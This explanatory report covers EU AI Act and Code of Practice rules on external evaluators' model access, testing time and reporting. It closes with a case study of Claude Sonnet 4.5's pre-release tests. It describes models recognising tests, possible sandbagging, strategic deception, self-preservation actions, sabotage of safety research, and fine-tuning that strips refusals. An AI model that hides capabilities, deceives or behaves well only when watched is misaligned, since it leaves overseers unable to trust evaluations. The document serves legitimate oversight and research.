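# Model access, testing time and publication rights for external evaluators under EU AI rules

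## The EU rules on outside testing and the kinds of access an evaluator can have

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that can write text or produce code and on which other companies build their products. The Act places stricter duties on companies whose general-purpose models have systemic risk. This risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market through the model's reach or its harm to things like public health and security, and can spread at scale through whatever people build on the model. The European Commission, in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, presumes that a model has systemic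 risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, and so do external evaluators, who are independent of the company and include government institutes, non-profit organisations and academics. What external evaluators can find out depends heavily on the access the company gives them, including which version of the model they can test and for how long. EU law governs some of this access, and promises in a voluntary code of practice cover some of it. The rest depends on private contracts or goodwill. People often fail to distinguish between these, which causes a lot of confusion about what evaluators are entitled to in Europe.

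### What the AI Act requires

Article 55(1), the central provision, requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it using standardised methods that match "the state of the art". The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document this testing. Article 55(1) also requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level and to report serious incidents.

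The paragraph does not specify how many days or what depth of access outside testers get, and it gives nobody outside the company a right to test. A provider could plausibly conclude that tests by its own staff satisfy it. The Commission could answer, with some force, that "the state of the art" in evaluation now includes independent testing, but it would have to argue the point because the wording does not settle it.

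### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a "voluntary tool", and the Commission and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) have confirmed that it is adequate for showing compliance with the Act. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is for the few whose models carry systemic risk, and "the Code" from here on means that chapter. Its signatories commit to assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

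Signing the Code changes how a provider proves that it obeys the law. The European Commission has said that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means, which Article 55(2) calls "alternative adequate means of compliance". However, the objectives at the head of the Code state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so a signatory could keep every promise in the Code and still be found in breach of Article 55. A signatory that gives an evaluator less than the Code provides for has broken a promise, but it seems the Commission would still have to show that the shortfall infringes the Act.

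In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, along with the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The others are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must prove compliance on transparency and copyright some other way. Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are not on the list. Meta had announced its refusal before the first signatures came in, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The first count was 26, and the Commission's page does not explain why the list has become shorter.

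The list of signatories is a poor guide to which firms have a systemic-risk model. Most of the 21 are smaller firms, and the Commission lets providers without such a model choose whether to sign the safety chapter. Except for xAI, the list also does not show which chapters each firm signed. The most important signatories for outside testing are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Meta did not sign, so the Code does not oblige it to give external evaluators anything, but Article 55 applies to Meta as it does to the others if it places a systemic-risk model on the EU market.

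### Dates, enforcement and fines

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Under Article 111, providers have until 2 August 2027 to make general-purpose models comply if they placed them on the market before 2 August 2025. An evaluator therefore has even less legal support for examining a model from 2024 than for examining a new release.

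The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act and postponed other parts of it, did not change these dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the new dates for "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software, while the duties on model providers and the power to fine them already apply.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Those powers include requests for information, requests for access to a model, orders to reduce a risk, fines, and withdrawal of a model from the market. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the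 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of these first requests covered independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. By late November it was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

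The European Commission's *Article 101* text, which includes the 2026 amendments, caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum applies only to companies with turnover below EUR 500 million; for a company with turnover of EUR 100 billion, the ceiling is EUR 3 billion. Some press reports wrongly give the figure as 7%, which is the ceiling (or EUR 35 million) for practices that the Act prohibits outright, such as social scoring (Legal 500). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the correct 3%.

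Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act's relevant provisions, fails to answer a request for information properly, fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, or fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation. Refusing an independent evaluator is not one of these grounds, so it could lead to a fine only if the Commission treated it as part of a wider infringement of Article 55. The Code can affect the size of a fine, because the Commission must take a provider's commitments under a code of practice into account when setting it.

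### Three routes to a model

An outsider may reach a systemic-risk model by one of three routes under these rules.

- **Testing before release:** a signatory brings in independent external evaluators, under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, while it is still assessing the model's risks.
- **Research after release:** under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a signatory gives selected independent evaluators free access to a model that is already on the market.
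- **Evaluation for the Commission:** under Article 92 of the Act the Commission can evaluate a model itself, and it can appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf.

Only the Commission's access is based directly on the Act. Outside testing before release and outside research after release depend on commitments by signatories. If a non-signatory gives outsiders access to its model, the parties agree the terms themselves.

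Both of the Code's routes require an "independent external" evaluator, a term the Code's glossary defines fairly strictly. The person or organisation must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions, with contractual safeguards and a conflict-of-interest policy to support this. The definition does not obviously rule out a fee, but it leaves open when a fee becomes financial dependence, which could matter to a small testing organisation with two or three large clients.

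### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Researchers usually describe the depth of access with three labels. The Code instead refers to particular items, such as activations, gradients and chains of thought, that evaluators should receive "as appropriate". The labels are still the easiest way to see why the depth of access matters.

With **black-box access**, the evaluator can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. This is roughly the access a paying customer has. To find out whether a model helps with break-ins to computer networks, the evaluator can phrase the request in a hundred ways and count the refusals. If the chain of thought is visible, it may include a statement that the request looks like a test, which would be a reason to distrust the count.

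**Grey-box access** adds some of the model's internals, such as output probabilities (the numbers a model assigns to each possible next piece of text) or activations (the intermediate values it computes). Suppose a model has a 0.001 probability of opening its response to some harmful request with a helpful answer, and a 0.999 probability of opening with a refusal. A black-box tester who sends the request 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing only refusals, and may well conclude that the safeguard holds. An attacker who sends it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one helpful opening. A grey-box tester who can see output probabilities can read the 0.001 directly after one request.

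**White-box access** is full access to a model's internals. The evaluator can use gradients, which show how the output would shift if the model's inputs or parameters changed slightly, and can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further. For example, an evaluator can train the model on a few hundred examples of compliance with harmful requests and then measure how much of the refusal behaviour survives. The result indicates what someone who stole the parameters could do, or what anyone could do if the model were free to download. White-box access is also a security risk, which the Code has signatories weigh when they decide how much access to give.

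A **helpful-only version** of a model is one that the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. If the ordinary version turns down a request for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the tester learns only that it refused that time, not whether it could have written one. The helpful-only version shows what the model could do, even to a tester with only black-box access. Some doubt remains, because a model might recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which the Code's glossary counts as deception.

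Under the Code's glossary, "model" in risk assessment generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. Testing only the consumer product would therefore leave some of these versions untested.

### What "appropriate" means in the Code

How much access a signatory must give depends largely on a few flexible terms in the Code. The Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A signatory can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative processes that go beyond the state of the art. "Best practice" means the processes that providers of systemic-risk models accept, at a given time, as the ones that best assess and mitigate the risk. The "state of the art" is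 "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

The companies themselves set the lowest level, best practice. If every large developer gave outside testers only black-box access, that would be best practice by definition, even if evaluators argued that it was useless. Companies have less control over the state of the art, because academics and government institutes also do leading research. For example, a provider that offered the same query access as its rivals would be following best practice. One that also let testers fine-tune the model, because published research shows that fine-tuning reveals abilities that querying misses, would be closer to the state of the art. If it then built a secure facility where testers could work on the parameters without being able to copy them, and nobody had done this before, it might reach the highest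 level.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which proposes standard levels of access, interprets the Code as requiring only a low level from signatories. It equates the Code's minimum with best practice and infers that this likely means black-box access before release, since that is what OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have described doing. This interpretation does not bind the AI Office. It has some support in the glossary, which expressly treats best practice as one way of being appropriate, and in the Code's principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk.

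In the first recital of the Code, however, signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Measure 3.2 goes further and requires evaluations to be at least state of the art. It is hard to see how an outside evaluator could meet that standard with only customary access, at least for risks where querying alone is known to miss things. The reading that customary access is enough is therefore the weaker one, though the text does not exclude it.

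In the passages on outside evaluators, signatories mostly promise "adequate" access, and the glossary does not define the word. Signatories have agreed to read the chapter in light of its purpose and any AI Office guidance, so the AI Office could narrow what counts as adequate. It also chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to keep the application of the Code coherent. Each signatory must record why it relied on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art process or more innovative process, and must give that record to the AI Office on request. Evaluators who think their access is inadequate have no equivalent right to see the reasoning.

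## What the Code requires for testing before release

Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets the terms for testing before release. Appendix 3.4 lists what a signatory gives the teams that evaluate its models, and Appendix 3.5 extends the list to external evaluators. Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show the full extent of what it can do. This section has a large effect on how much access external evaluators need, although it does not mention them.

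These terms apply to the full risk assessment that a signatory completes before it places a systemic-risk model on the market. The lighter tests that companies run during development, such as automated benchmarks, do not have to meet Appendix 3. After release, a signatory repeats the full assessment if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, for example if new tools make the model much more capable. It also normally updates the assessment of its most capable models every six months. It can reuse earlier results that still hold, so outside testers would not necessarily have to redo all their work each time.

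### What evaluation teams receive

Signatories promise to give evaluation teams enough access to carry out the evaluations in Appendix 3. This includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores a model converts into output probabilities), chains of thought, other technical details, and the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version.

Testers who can read activations can train a simple classifier to look for signs that the model recognises a test. With gradients, they can search automatically for strange strings of text that make the model stop refusing, which is much faster than guessing at prompts. Chains of thought sometimes show a model planning to do badly on purpose, but the written reasoning does not always match whatever produced the answer.

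Signatories also promise to give evaluators the model specification (how the company intends the model to behave), the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message), relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results, as appropriate for the risk and the evaluation method. Training data matters because the model may have memorised test answers. If a model answers 170 of 200 questions about dangerous viruses correctly, but 100 of the questions were in its training data, the score is a poor measure of its ability. Evaluators can find this out only if the company shares the data or searches it for them. Past results help evaluators spend their time on things nobody has tested yet.

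The list does not mention details of a company's safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests. An evaluator testing those filters would benefit from knowing how they work and could reasonably ask, since under the glossary the items after the word "including" are a minimum and others can be added.

Evaluators must have enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the evaluations. The appropriate amount depends on the risk, the evaluation method and how new the method is. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

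The remaining resources are compute, staff and engineering support. The compute budget should allow for long, parallel and repeat runs. Engineering support includes checking results for software bugs or refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

How long an evaluation takes depends partly on how much compute the evaluator can use. For example, an evaluator who wants ten attempts at each of 50 hacking tasks, with each attempt taking the model eight hours, needs 4,000 hours of running time. This takes about 167 days if the company's limits allow only one attempt at a time, but just over four days with 40 attempts in parallel. A company could therefore give an evaluator 20 business days and still make the evaluation impossible through its usage limits.

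### How the list applies to external evaluators

Appendix 3.4 covers evaluation teams in general. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories ensure that qualified independent external evaluators test the model in addition to the company's own tests. Signatories give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources "pursuant to Appendix 3.4", so the whole list there applies to them, including the example of 20 business days. The main difference is that a signatory can rely on the external evaluators' own assurances that they have enough staff.

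The commitment applies to each systemic risk separately. If a company hires a biosecurity group to test whether its model helps with biological weapons, it still needs someone to evaluate the risks of cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, unless an exemption applies. One organisation could cover several risks if it has the expertise.

The Code introduces its list of access items, which includes activations and gradients, with "including, as appropriate". A company can leave out an item that is not appropriate for a particular test, but it should have a reason related to that test. Summaries of the Code tend to make the list look looser than it is. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, introduces the items with "e.g.", as though they were only examples.

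### Whether black-box access is enough

Appendix 3.4 requires enough access to conduct evaluations "pursuant to this Appendix 3", which must meet the elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2. Under that standard, testers must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. They must minimise the risk that they fail to draw out what the model can do, or that the model deceives them, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Appendix 3.2 suggests methods such as fine-tuning, better prompts, higher rate limits, more computing power for each answer, and scaffolding, which is software around a model that helps it plan and use tools.

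Testers also have to be at least as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it in the scenario under study. Criminals who stole the model's parameters could fine-tune it until it stops refusing, so a realistic evaluation of that scenario needs either fine-tuning or a version without the refusals. Black-box access comes much closer to what a criminal with an ordinary paid account has, although testers would still need high rate limits, since a determined criminal could open many accounts.

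Testers must also match the model's expected use, including its tools and scaffolding. An evaluator who can only send messages through a chat window would struggle to do this for a model that customers will use to write and run software. The European Commission cites this paragraph of the Code when discussing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), although it describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

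A company has three fairly good arguments for giving outside evaluators less access. It could say that its competitors give only black-box access, or that its own team has already met the elicitation standard, so outsiders only need to provide a second opinion. It could also cite security, which signatories consider when deciding how much heightened access is adequate.

The argument from competitors is weak here because Appendix 3.2 specifically asks for at least the state of the art. The argument about a second opinion is also weak, because external evaluators work under the same Appendix 3 as the internal team. The security argument is stronger, since access to parameters or unlimited logits could help someone steal a model, and a small evaluator might have worse security than a large AI company. However, signatories also agree to implement appropriate security measures for the evaluations,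 which suggests that they should first look for a safe way to give access.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find latent risks, and they discuss technical safeguards for remote evaluations that protect both the evaluator and the company's data. The AI Office also seems to regard deeper access as part of serious evaluation work. When it invited experts to a workshop on external evaluators, it gave white-box evaluations as an example of the in-depth work that would qualify an applicant (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

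Black-box access to the consumer product is therefore unlikely to be adequate by itself for measuring dangerous capabilities. Black-box access to a helpful-only version, with visible chains of thought and high rate limits, would be much easier to justify. It might be all an evaluator needs for a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. It would be less convincing for detecting sandbagging, because the model's outputs may be misleading.

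A signatory that gave external evaluators too little model access or testing time would break a commitment in the Code, but would not necessarily breach the AI Act.

### When a signatory can do without external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 has two exemptions. One is for similarly safe models. A typical case might be a company that assessed a large model in the spring and releases a smaller, cheaper version in the autumn. It can use the earlier model as a "safe reference model" if it meets three conditions:

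- It does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the systemic risk.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- It knows of no difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

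The comparison applies to one risk at a time. A new model that is much better at hacking but no better at biology could be exempt from outside testing on biological weapons while still needing it for cyber-attacks. Flagship models probably won't be exempt for most risks, because they usually score higher than their predecessors.

The choice of reference model is a weakness in this exemption. A model that reached the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025 can serve as the reference even if no outsider tested it, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A later model can serve once it has been through the full risk assessment and the AI Office has received its Model Report. The wording does not seem to stop a company from using an exempt model as the reference for the next one, so several small increases in capability could add up without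 any outsider testing the result. Signatories have to include a safety margin for uncertainty, which limits this problem but may not solve it.

If a reference model loses its status, for instance because new evidence shows it is dangerous, the company has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

The other exemption applies when a signatory fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, "such as through a public call open for 20 business days", and promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. In principle this could lead it to delay a release or add safeguards, but the Code does not specify how much weight the uncertainty should have.

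This resembles a proposal from the European think tank interface, whose *Position Statement* recommended external assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The think tank saw this as a way to accommodate a young industry while giving new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market. The Code's public call is also open for four weeks (20 business days), but it is only one example of a search.

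A company can find a qualified evaluator and still fail to appoint one. For example, two qualified organisations might answer a public call but turn down the work because the company offers five days of testing and a very restrictive contract. On a literal reading of the Code, the company has failed to appoint an evaluator despite searching. Excusing it on that basis would defeat the purpose of Appendix 3.5, so the AI Office would probably reject the argument.

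### Whether 20 business days is a minimum

The wording supports reading 20 business days as more than an illustration but less than a fixed minimum. "For example" shows that it is not a universal rule. "At least" makes it the bottom of a range, and "most" implies that the range suits the majority of risks and methods. A company that gives an evaluator ten days should therefore be able to explain why the test is an exception. A good explanation might be that the evaluator is rerunning an established automated benchmark that it used on the previous model.

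A company can't assume that 20 days is always enough. A new test for whether a model can sabotage AI research could take months to build, and the Code mentions how new a method is as a reason to vary the testing time.

The example also doesn't define a day of testing. The time covers designing and debugging tests and analysing results, as well as running the tests. A company could therefore argue that an evaluator had 20 business days if it spent eight preparing tests without the model, seven testing the model and five analysing results. The evaluator would probably reply that it can't debug a test properly without the model. The Code also doesn't specify whether the days must be consecutive, or whether the count restarts if the company replaces the model with a newer version during testing.

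These details could matter as much as the total number of days. An evaluator that receives a weaker early version for 18 days and the final version for two has had 20 days of access, but it has learned much less than one that had the final version for all 20.

### A calendar for a release on 5 October 2026

A signatory that follows the 20-day example and wants to release a model on Monday 5 October 2026 has to start testing by Monday 7 September, because the last business day before release is Friday 2 October. If it has no evaluator and wants to hold a public call for 20 business days first, it has to open the call by Monday 10 August.

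Under this schedule, testing starts on the first business day after the call closes, and the company has no business day left to read the final results before release. The table compares this schedule with one that allows a week for contracts and a week for acting on the results.

| Step | Shortest schedule | Schedule with two extra weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Public call opens | 10 August | 27 July |
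| Public call closes | 4 September | 21 August |
| Company selects evaluator and signs contract | No time allowed | 24–28 August |
| Testing starts | 7 September | 31 August |
| Testing ends | 2 October | 25 September |
| Company considers results | No time allowed | 28 September–2 October |
| Release | 5 October | 5 October |

Even the longer schedule is optimistic, because it allows only a week to negotiate a confidentiality agreement, set up secure accounts and run any background checks. A serious finding on 25 September might also require new safeguards and another round of assessment, since signatories can release a model only once they have determined that its risks are acceptable.

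Labor Day in the United States, where most of the largest signatories are based, falls on 7 September 2026. Excluding that day moves the start of testing in the shortest schedule to Friday 4 September and the start of the call to Friday 7 August.

A company that already works with qualified evaluators does not need a public call. A company could also open a call months earlier, before it has finished training the model, which would be sensible because the Code asks for an early search. The August date is the latest one that leaves room for both periods of 20 business days.

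### Confidentiality, security and background checks

External evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk they are testing, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and appropriate information security protocols. They must also agree to protect commercially confidential information if they need access to it.

That last condition is fairly narrow. An evaluator that receives only an ordinary interface to a helpful-only model may need much less confidential information than one that sees training data or architecture details. The condition covers commercial secrets and doesn't mention the evaluator's findings. A contract can restrict those too, which raises the separate question of who controls publication.

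The promise of adequate access does not override Appendix 4.4, point (1), under which signatories run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased model parameters or to the systems that manage access to them. A company can therefore check an external evaluator's staff before letting them work directly with the parameters.

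The provision gives much less support for checks on someone who only sends prompts through an interface, because that person cannot normally read or change the parameters. Fine-tuning is harder to classify. An evaluator might upload training examples through an interface and get access to a modified copy without seeing the parameters. It is unclear whether this is "write access", and a cautious company might run the checks anyway.

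Background checks need not be an obstacle if the company starts them early. Signatories can also replace the security measures listed in Appendix 4 with alternatives that achieve the same objective. For example, a company could let evaluators work at its premises on a machine that cannot copy model parameters to the outside.

Another security measure conflicts more directly with evaluators' work. Appendix 4.3 suggests limiting the rate of a model's outputs to make it harder to steal unreleased parameters through an interface, but Appendix 3.2 has signatories adapt rate limits so that testers can elicit the model's full abilities. A company could resolve this by setting higher limits for a few approved evaluators and protecting their accounts more carefully. If it applied the same limits to everyone, it would risk falling short of the elicitation standard.

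### Who can see the test inputs and outputs

Signatories agree not to undermine external evaluations by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluators' express permission. Evaluators often reuse their tests, so this also protects later evaluations. If a company kept 300 private questions about dangerous viruses and trained its next model on them, that model's score would be meaningless. A company could also read the logs during testing and block only the exact prompts that had worked, which might lead the evaluator to overestimate the safeguards.

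The commitment is difficult to apply to normal company systems. Many AI companies keep logs to detect misuse, and their filters scan requests as they arrive, which is arguably a form of analysis. An evaluator testing those filters needs them switched on. In practice, the evaluator can permit some uses, such as automatic filtering, and refuse others, such as training. The evaluator should do this before testing starts, because the Code requires express permission.

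The commitment also has to be compatible with the Model Report, the safety report that a signatory gives the AI Office. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If one of these evaluations is external, the signatory needs the evaluator's permission to keep the samples, or the evaluator has to supply them.

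The Code does not clearly prevent a company from making permission a condition of access. A large government institute could refuse such a condition. Evaluators with less bargaining power, such as small organisations that depend on access for their work, may find it much harder to refuse and are likely to be less protected.

### What the AI Office learns about access

Under Measure 7.3(1)(g), a signatory describes in its Model Report the access and other resources it gave its internal evaluation teams and external evaluators, which lets the AI Office compare the two. If the internal team had a helpful-only version for eight weeks and the external evaluator had the consumer version for one week, the AI Office could ask the signatory to explain the difference.

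The signatory can instead arrange for the external evaluators to send this information directly to the AI Office when the signatory submits its Model Report. This would probably give the AI Office a more reliable account, because evaluators know what they couldn't test. However, the signatory chooses between these routes, and the Code does not require it to show evaluators its own description before submitting it, so they may never see a description they would dispute.

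The Model Report also covers whether and how external evaluators' input informed the decision to release the model. It includes their available reports, subject to confidentiality. If no external evaluator took part, the signatory must justify its use of an exemption.

Signatories normally give the AI Office the report by the time they place the model on the market. They can submit it up to 15 business days later if they provide an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith. For the release on 5 October, the full report could arrive as late as 26 October. The interim report has to explain how external input affected the decision to release but does not have to describe the evaluators' access. The AI Office might therefore not learn until three weeks after the release that an evaluator had only a few days with the model.

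The public may never learn from the signatory what access evaluators had. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the summaries need only include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the mitigations.

Companies that have not signed the Code do not have these reporting commitments, but the AI Office can still use Article 91 of the AI Act to request the information it needs to check their compliance with Article 55. According to Mondaq, the request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

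### AI Office guidance in 2026

On 9 October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Reuters that regulators were giving companies guidance on evaluating their models and on the time required for assessments. Recommendations from a scientific panel of 60 experts would also inform the process, according to the Reuters story, carried by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). The story does not give a number of days or name a document, and it is unclear whether the guidance covers external evaluators or only the companies' own tests.

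The scientific panel held its second regular meeting, the first in person, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Guidance from the AI Office could change how signatories apply the Code, for instance by clarifying that the 20 business days start when an evaluator receives working access to the model. Changing the Code itself is slower. The European Commission plans to review it at least every two years and would invite signatories to sign any updated version. Signatories can withdraw at any time, which might make the AI Office cautious about issuing guidance that turns the 20-day example into a strict minimum. Published guidance would help outside evaluators much more than private advice to companies, because evaluators could cite it when negotiating access.

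The AI Office may also lack the staff to produce detailed guidance quickly. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code praised the Office's employees but warned that it had few of them. They also worried that the Office lacked the capacity to follow trends at the frontier of AI development.

The AI Office's most visible work on external evaluation in 2026 concerned who should do the testing. On 15 July it held an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations on a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which presents the workshop report of 21 October, describes feedback on how to score financial and management independence. It does not mention depth of access,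 testing time or confidentiality. The AI Office says the report reflects its current views, which may change.

The scoring system could still affect access indirectly. If the AI Office sets a high bar, fewer organisations will qualify, and a company can more easily claim that it could not appoint anyone. That claim becomes harder to make if the Office publishes a list of those that qualify.

On its page about the workshop, the Commission also describes the involvement of external evaluators as a key element in assessing and mitigating systemic risk, "as set out in" Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act. That provision requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention external evaluators. The Commission seems to regard outside testing as part of the legal duty itself, which could matter for companies that have not signed the Code. But this is only a sentence on a web page,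 and a company could challenge the Commission's interpretation.

The AI Office also discusses the Code with signatories in their taskforce. The July 2026 meeting covered monitoring how people use models after release, clauses that allow a company to take more risk if a competitor does, and copyright. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports no discussion of evaluators' access or time.

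By late November the AI Office was seeking experts for another workshop. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks for input on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, which presumably means evaluations by outsiders who work inside the company. These evaluators might get deeper access and more time than a 20-day test before release would allow, but they would also depend more on the company, which could make it harder for them to meet the Code's definition of independence.

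## Versions and days evaluators received: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, about eight weeks after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. Both companies have signed the Code, and each described the external tests done before launch in a system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model. Most public information about the evaluators' access therefore comes from the companies themselves.

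### Claude Sonnet 4.5

According to its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic shared the model before release with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, an independent non-profit. Both tested it for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer or user wants, such as deceiving people or resisting replacement.

AISI got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September. Anthropic released the model the following Monday, which left AISI at most five business days before release, a quarter of the 20 in the Code's example. AISI spent some of that time writing, because it and Apollo both sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings "on fairly short notice" for inclusion in the system card. Anthropic gives no dates for Apollo's access.

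Anthropic describes what it shared as "late pre-deployment snapshots", which are copies of a model saved before it is finished. The evaluators' summaries in the same card refer to an "early snapshot". Both descriptions could be right, since a copy saved late in training still predates the released version. Anthropic found no significant differences between the snapshots and the released model in the behaviour that it or the evaluators studied. An outsider could check this only by repeating the tests after release.

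Apollo's findings refer to the contents of the model's chain of thought, so Apollo could read it. Anthropic's account of the external tests does not mention activations, gradients, fine-tuning, training data or a helpful-only version. The lack of a helpful-only version matters less here than in a test of bioweapons knowledge, because an evaluator testing whether a model tends to deceive its users needs the version those users will get.

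The lack of access to the model's internals matters more, because the main doubt about the results was whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Apollo found strategic deception in 0% of cases, compared with up to 12% for other models, depending on the task. But the model's reasoning referred unambiguously to being tested 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.1. In at least some cases, the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed this awareness. Apollo could not rule out that the low deception rates were partly due to the model recognising the tests.

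AISI saw a similar pattern. The model commented on being in an evaluation in 16.6% of its scenarios, against 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. It acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. AISI warned that these figures were useful only for comparing models, not for estimating how often the behaviour would occur in normal use. It called the work a "preliminary exploration" and had taken only initial steps to check whether the results held up when it changed details of the scenarios.

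AISI also built its tests partly on a scenario from Anthropic's research and a pre-release version of an evaluation tool that Anthropic had shared. This is a sensible way to get results in a few days, but an evaluator who uses the company's tools may also miss problems those tools don't detect, which an independent test is supposed to catch.

Anthropic saw the model refuse or point out suspicious scenarios in about 13% of the transcripts from its own automated tests, and called this an urgent sign that the scenarios needed to be more realistic. It still considered its overall evidence sound, partly because the model had behaved much the same in pilot use as in evaluations. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on evidence that only the company had. Anthropic's white-box investigation also suggested that some scenarios probably triggered suspicions that the model did not put into words.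 Apollo and AISI would have needed access to the model's internals to look for these unstated suspicions.

AISI tested Sonnet 4.5 again after its release. Its website lists a blog post from 26 November 2025 on alignment tests of Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release copy of Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) later described the methods more fully. AISI tested whether models acting as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research, and whether they could tell tests from real use. This work shows that AISI still had a good deal to examine when Sonnet 4.5 went on sale, but it covered four models, so it doesn't show how long a thorough test of Sonnet 4.5 alone would have taken.

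Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic kept to the Code. Anthropic could argue that evaluators who adapt existing tools need less than 20 days, although the evaluators called their work "preliminary", which weakens that argument. The Code also asks for external testing of each systemic risk, and these tests covered only behaviour relevant to loss of control. Anthropic may have had other testers for the remaining risks, or it may have relied on the exemption for similarly safe models. Its Model Report, which is not normally public, should explain this.

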